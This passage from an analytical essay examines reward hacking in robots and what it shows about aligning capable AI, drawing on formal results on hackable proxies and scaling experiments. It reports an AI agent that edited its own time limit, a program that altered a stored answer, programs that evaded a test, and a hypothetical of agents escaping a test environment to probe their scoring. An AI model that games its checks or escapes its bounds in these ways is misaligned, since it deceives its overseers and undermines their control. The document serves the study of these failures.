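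Using the same filter in training and in the later stages also matters. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a filter added only after training can force the robot into safe but inferior behaviour, and most such filters intervene only when the robot is about to do something unsafe.

Strict limits rule out good motions along with bad ones, even when the filter works perfectly. The proof that filtering does not reduce performance compares only policies that respect the limits. A height limit would have kept the drone of Zou and colleagues from saving power by perching on the ceiling. A penalty for leaving the states that a trusted walking policy visits would probably have kept the six-legged robot from learning to walk on its elbows.

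Designers can partly avoid this drawback by applying the strictest limits only to hardware. In simulation, they can let the search try any gait, as Cully and colleagues did. If it finds an odd but promising motion, they can decide whether to change the limit before a real robot tries it.

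## What these cases show about aligning more capable systems

Writers on AI safety often cite misbehaving robots as early examples of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. They argue that designers state a task imperfectly, that training finds behaviour that scores well under the imperfect statement, and that better training finds more such behaviour. They conclude that a system that writes software or manages a road network could do far more damage than a drone on a ceiling. The robot cases are good evidence for the start of this argument, at least for robots. The later steps need other evidence, which is of uneven quality.

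### Wrong assumptions outside the simulator

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant even to systems deployed outside a simulator, because the false assumptions behind these exploits have counterparts in the real world. For example, the designers of a system that optimises traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough system could find one and use it. More complex tasks leave room for more such assumptions.

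A system acting in the world might also change how people or computers judge it, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. The traffic system, for example, could nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. A drone in a simulator can't do this, so most robot cases provide no evidence about it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives some mathematical support for treating simulator exploits as a form of faulty reward. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that for every such reversal, some faulty reward produces the same reversal under the correct physics. Faulty rewards are the broader class, because they can also cause reversals that no error in the physics could. For example, if a reward depends only on which button a robot presses, and every policy chooses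 buttons without reacting to the robot's situation, then rewarding the wrong button can change which policy scores higher, but a physics error can't. The proof constructs a special reward for each reversal, so it doesn't follow that the same remedies work for simulator exploits and faulty rewards.

### How rare a safe proxy is

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can safely train on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

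J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This proxy is therefore hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom gives a proxy that can't be hacked, because any improvement in it adds at least 1 point and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward can't fall.

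A proxy reward that is safe when the robot either always or never cleans each room can become unsafe if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 points under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, although it is worse under the true reward.

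The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the robot's possible policies include some policy and every policy that differs from it by small changes in its action probabilities, and that neither reward gives all policies the same return. Then the two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically.

The reason is geometric. A return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a map, each reward function is a flat slope over it. If two slopes don't face in exactly the same direction, some path goes up one and down the other. This is still true among policies close to the best proxy return, because small steps in every direction are possible there. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

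A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies whose visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added the condition on visit frequencies, which the original proof had used without stating. But training adjusts a network's weights continuously rather than choosing from a short list.

The theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem. It covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions, and a small network may be unable to vary its behaviour in every direction. It also counts a reversal of any size between any two policies, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that people have usually avoided the problem in practice so far. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate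 Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which compares the trained policy with a trusted one. A proxy with a few harmless reversals can satisfy that definition.

For simulator errors, there is also a result about the size of a reversal. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the simulator never misplaces more than 1% of the probability of what happens next. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible return, and let δ be the simulator's error, here 0.01. Rearranging the formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the largest possible reversal as

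h(h − 1) ÷ (h − 1 + 1/δ)

This is about 0.8 points out of a possible 10 with γ = 0.9, and about 50 out of a possible 100 with γ = 0.99. A simulator that is reliable enough for short-sighted policies can therefore be badly misleading for far-sighted ones. This part of the theory applies to more capable systems because people will want to use them for longer tasks.

### Larger networks under flawed rewards

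Experiments can test whether training finds a loophole. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks of different sizes on them. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks usually scored higher on the flawed reward, but they did worse on the true goal in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, performance dropped abruptly at a certain size.

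| Task | Flaw in the reward | Larger networks worse on the true goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes, abruptly |
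| Insulin | health risk instead of cost | yes, gradually |
| Riverraid, a flying game | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no |

The clearest abrupt change came when Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed on a highway with an entry ramp. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway moved faster, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this behaviour.

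Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making a policy more capable. Finer control of the cars and more accurate information about the epidemic left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered it.

The researchers put the flaws in deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The insulin result also depends on what one calls the true goal. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because it cost more. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Many patients would probably pay more than that to avoid an emergency visit.

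Capability also helped in one case. With the penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the true score as well. The experiments therefore support the limited claim that a stronger search is more likely to exploit a flaw if exploiting it yields more reward than doing the task. All of these networks were specialised controllers, so extending the claim to systems that understand language requires further evidence.

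### Whether foundation models keep the fault

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They conclude that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, keep the faults of earlier systems and can "supercharge" them, even though a model trained on human writing might be expected to understand what a designer meant.

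One example comes from NetHack, a game set in a dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's idea of progress to reward exploration, and trained a policy to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The policy met the game's test for success in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods, but without ever leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which was all the game's reward checked. The researchers suspect that better exploration exposed a loophole earlier methods had missed. The language model helped to train this policy but did not choose its actions.

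Other accounts involve language models more directly. When the AI Scientist, which uses them to run experiments and write papers, exceeded its two-hour limit, it edited the limit instead of speeding up its code. In FunSearch, which evolves programs written by a language model, one program found the correct answer stored on the computer and changed it.

In one account from the game Minecraft, a policy trained on videos of people playing found a glitch that gave it the reward for an item without making the item. A version with extra training on the opening minutes of human play did not exploit the glitch, probably because it could already make basic tools, which lead to larger rewards later. Extra training on human play can therefore prevent an exploit if the intended behaviour eventually leads to more reward, but it is less clear that it would help if the exploit led to more.

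The accounts are good evidence that foundation models do not remove the fault. The claim that these models make it worse rests mainly on a few cases such as NetHack, where a new method found what older methods had not.

### Are these just bugs that engineers fix?

In most robot cases, someone noticed the problem and fixed it. This can work on expensive hardware too. Dharna and colleagues describe a policy that controlled the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The policy kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the policy's control and retrained it successfully. An engineer could reasonably call this normal development work.

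Fixing one exploit does not prevent the training process from finding others. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders first learned to carry a wall away across an endless field. After the researchers enclosed the field, the players found physics errors that let them surf on boxes and push ramps out of reach.

Fixing bugs also depends on someone recognising a bad result before it does much harm. That is usually possible with robots, since anyone can see a bicycle riding in circles. It may not be possible with a system whose work is too complicated for its supervisors to check, or one that can do irreversible damage on its first attempt. So the objection holds for most robots but is a weak reason for confidence about such systems.

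### Failures of skill

Anyone arguing from robots to AI alignment should leave out the cases where the robot would have scored higher by doing the task. These include the walker that stood still, the drone that hovered below its landing platform and the six-legged robot that walked on its back. A better search would tend to fix these behaviours, so they support the objection that greater capability helps.

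The quadcopter resting on the ceiling and the line-following Lego robot had rewards that gave them no reason to do anything else. The boat race is another strong example, since Dharna and colleagues report that the circling boat scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

Designers can usually check whether an unintended behaviour comes from the reward or from the search. They can script the intended behaviour, or steer the robot through it by hand, and add up its reward under the stated formula. If it scores more than the learned behaviour, the problem is in the search, and otherwise it is in the reward.

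### Policies that know nothing about their designers

The most serious alignment worries concern a system that understands its designers, predicts what they will check and acts to avoid correction. A network that turns 18 sensor readings into four motor commands can do none of this.

However, some behaviour that looks like deception doesn't need such understanding. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues on self-copying computer programs. The experimenters tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test, so fast copiers survived. The gripper that moved in front of the camera had likewise learned only that this position earned approval.

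But in both cases, the search tried the same test many times. A motor policy can't prepare for a kind of inspection that never affected its training, whereas a language model may recognise one immediately. In a 2024 memory test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents and remarked that someone might have put it there as a test. The objection therefore still holds, and robot cases are not evidence for or against planned deception.

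To see the difference, suppose language-model agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Agents that tried to find out about their scoring while they worked would resemble a robot that exploits its reward. The score would matter more than what the designers wanted it to measure, and the behaviour would cross a boundary that they had assumed was secure. But the quadcopter never investigates its reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the network, and the finished policy would stay on the ceiling even if someone deleted the formula. The agents' behaviour would be closer to reward tampering, although understanding a scorer is not the same as altering it. The robot cases might lead someone to expect trouble with the score, but not to expect agents to investigate it.

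### Anecdotes and rates

Collections of surprising behaviours can't show how often training goes wrong, because people don't submit anecdotes about robots that learned to walk as intended. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, but this is a professional judgement, not a count. Some experiments, such as the hardware tests of the Open Ant, give a rate for one setup, but these figures don't establish a rate across tasks.

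This objection applies fully to any claim about how often these behaviours occur. It is weaker against the claim that the problem is general, because very different methods have produced similar exploits. An evolutionary search found the robot that walked on its elbows, and a method based on reinforcement learning found the humanoid that glided on its hips. If one failure could be disastrous, designers have to take it seriously even without knowing the rate. They do need a rate to decide how much to spend on prevention, and researchers could estimate one by choosing a set of tasks in advance and reporting every training run.

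### A correct reward and a wrong aim

A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that did well in training but competently pursued a different aim in new conditions. In one example, a simulated player had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, accompanied by an expert that visited them correctly. The player learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the player followed the partner and kept losing points, scoring worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

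Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill, as when they turned the player's view upside down and the player got stuck. To count as goal misgeneralisation, a failure must leave the system's skills intact, and the system must be capable of the intended task but perform some other task nearly perfectly. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so it can apply to a motor policy.

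The quadcopter could fail in this way as well. Suppose that its reward correctly measures the distance to a target, but that the target is always just under the ceiling during training. Flying to the target and flying to the ceiling then earn almost the same return, and the policy may learn either. To find out what went wrong with a drone that is found on the ceiling, a tester can put the target at 1 metre and compare three possible faults:

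| | Reward only for staying airborne | Correct reward, wrong aim learned | Correct reward, too little skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone does | rests on the ceiling | rests on the ceiling | drifts or falls |
| Reward under the stated formula | full | low | low |
| Effect of retraining with targets at many heights | none | quick correction | slow improvement, if any |

The logged reward would distinguish the first two faults, which would look the same on video. Retraining then confirms the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues saw a similar correction in a simple game where a player collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Policies trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Policies trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, switched to apples.

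Whether a fault counts as a specification error depends partly on definitions. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so for them, always placing the target under the ceiling would also be a specification error. Fixing that fault would still require more varied training, whereas a faulty reward needs to be replaced.

Nearly all the robot cases above come from a faulty reward, a faulty simulator or a weak search, so they provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralisation occurs. A designer with a perfect reward would still have to test for it.
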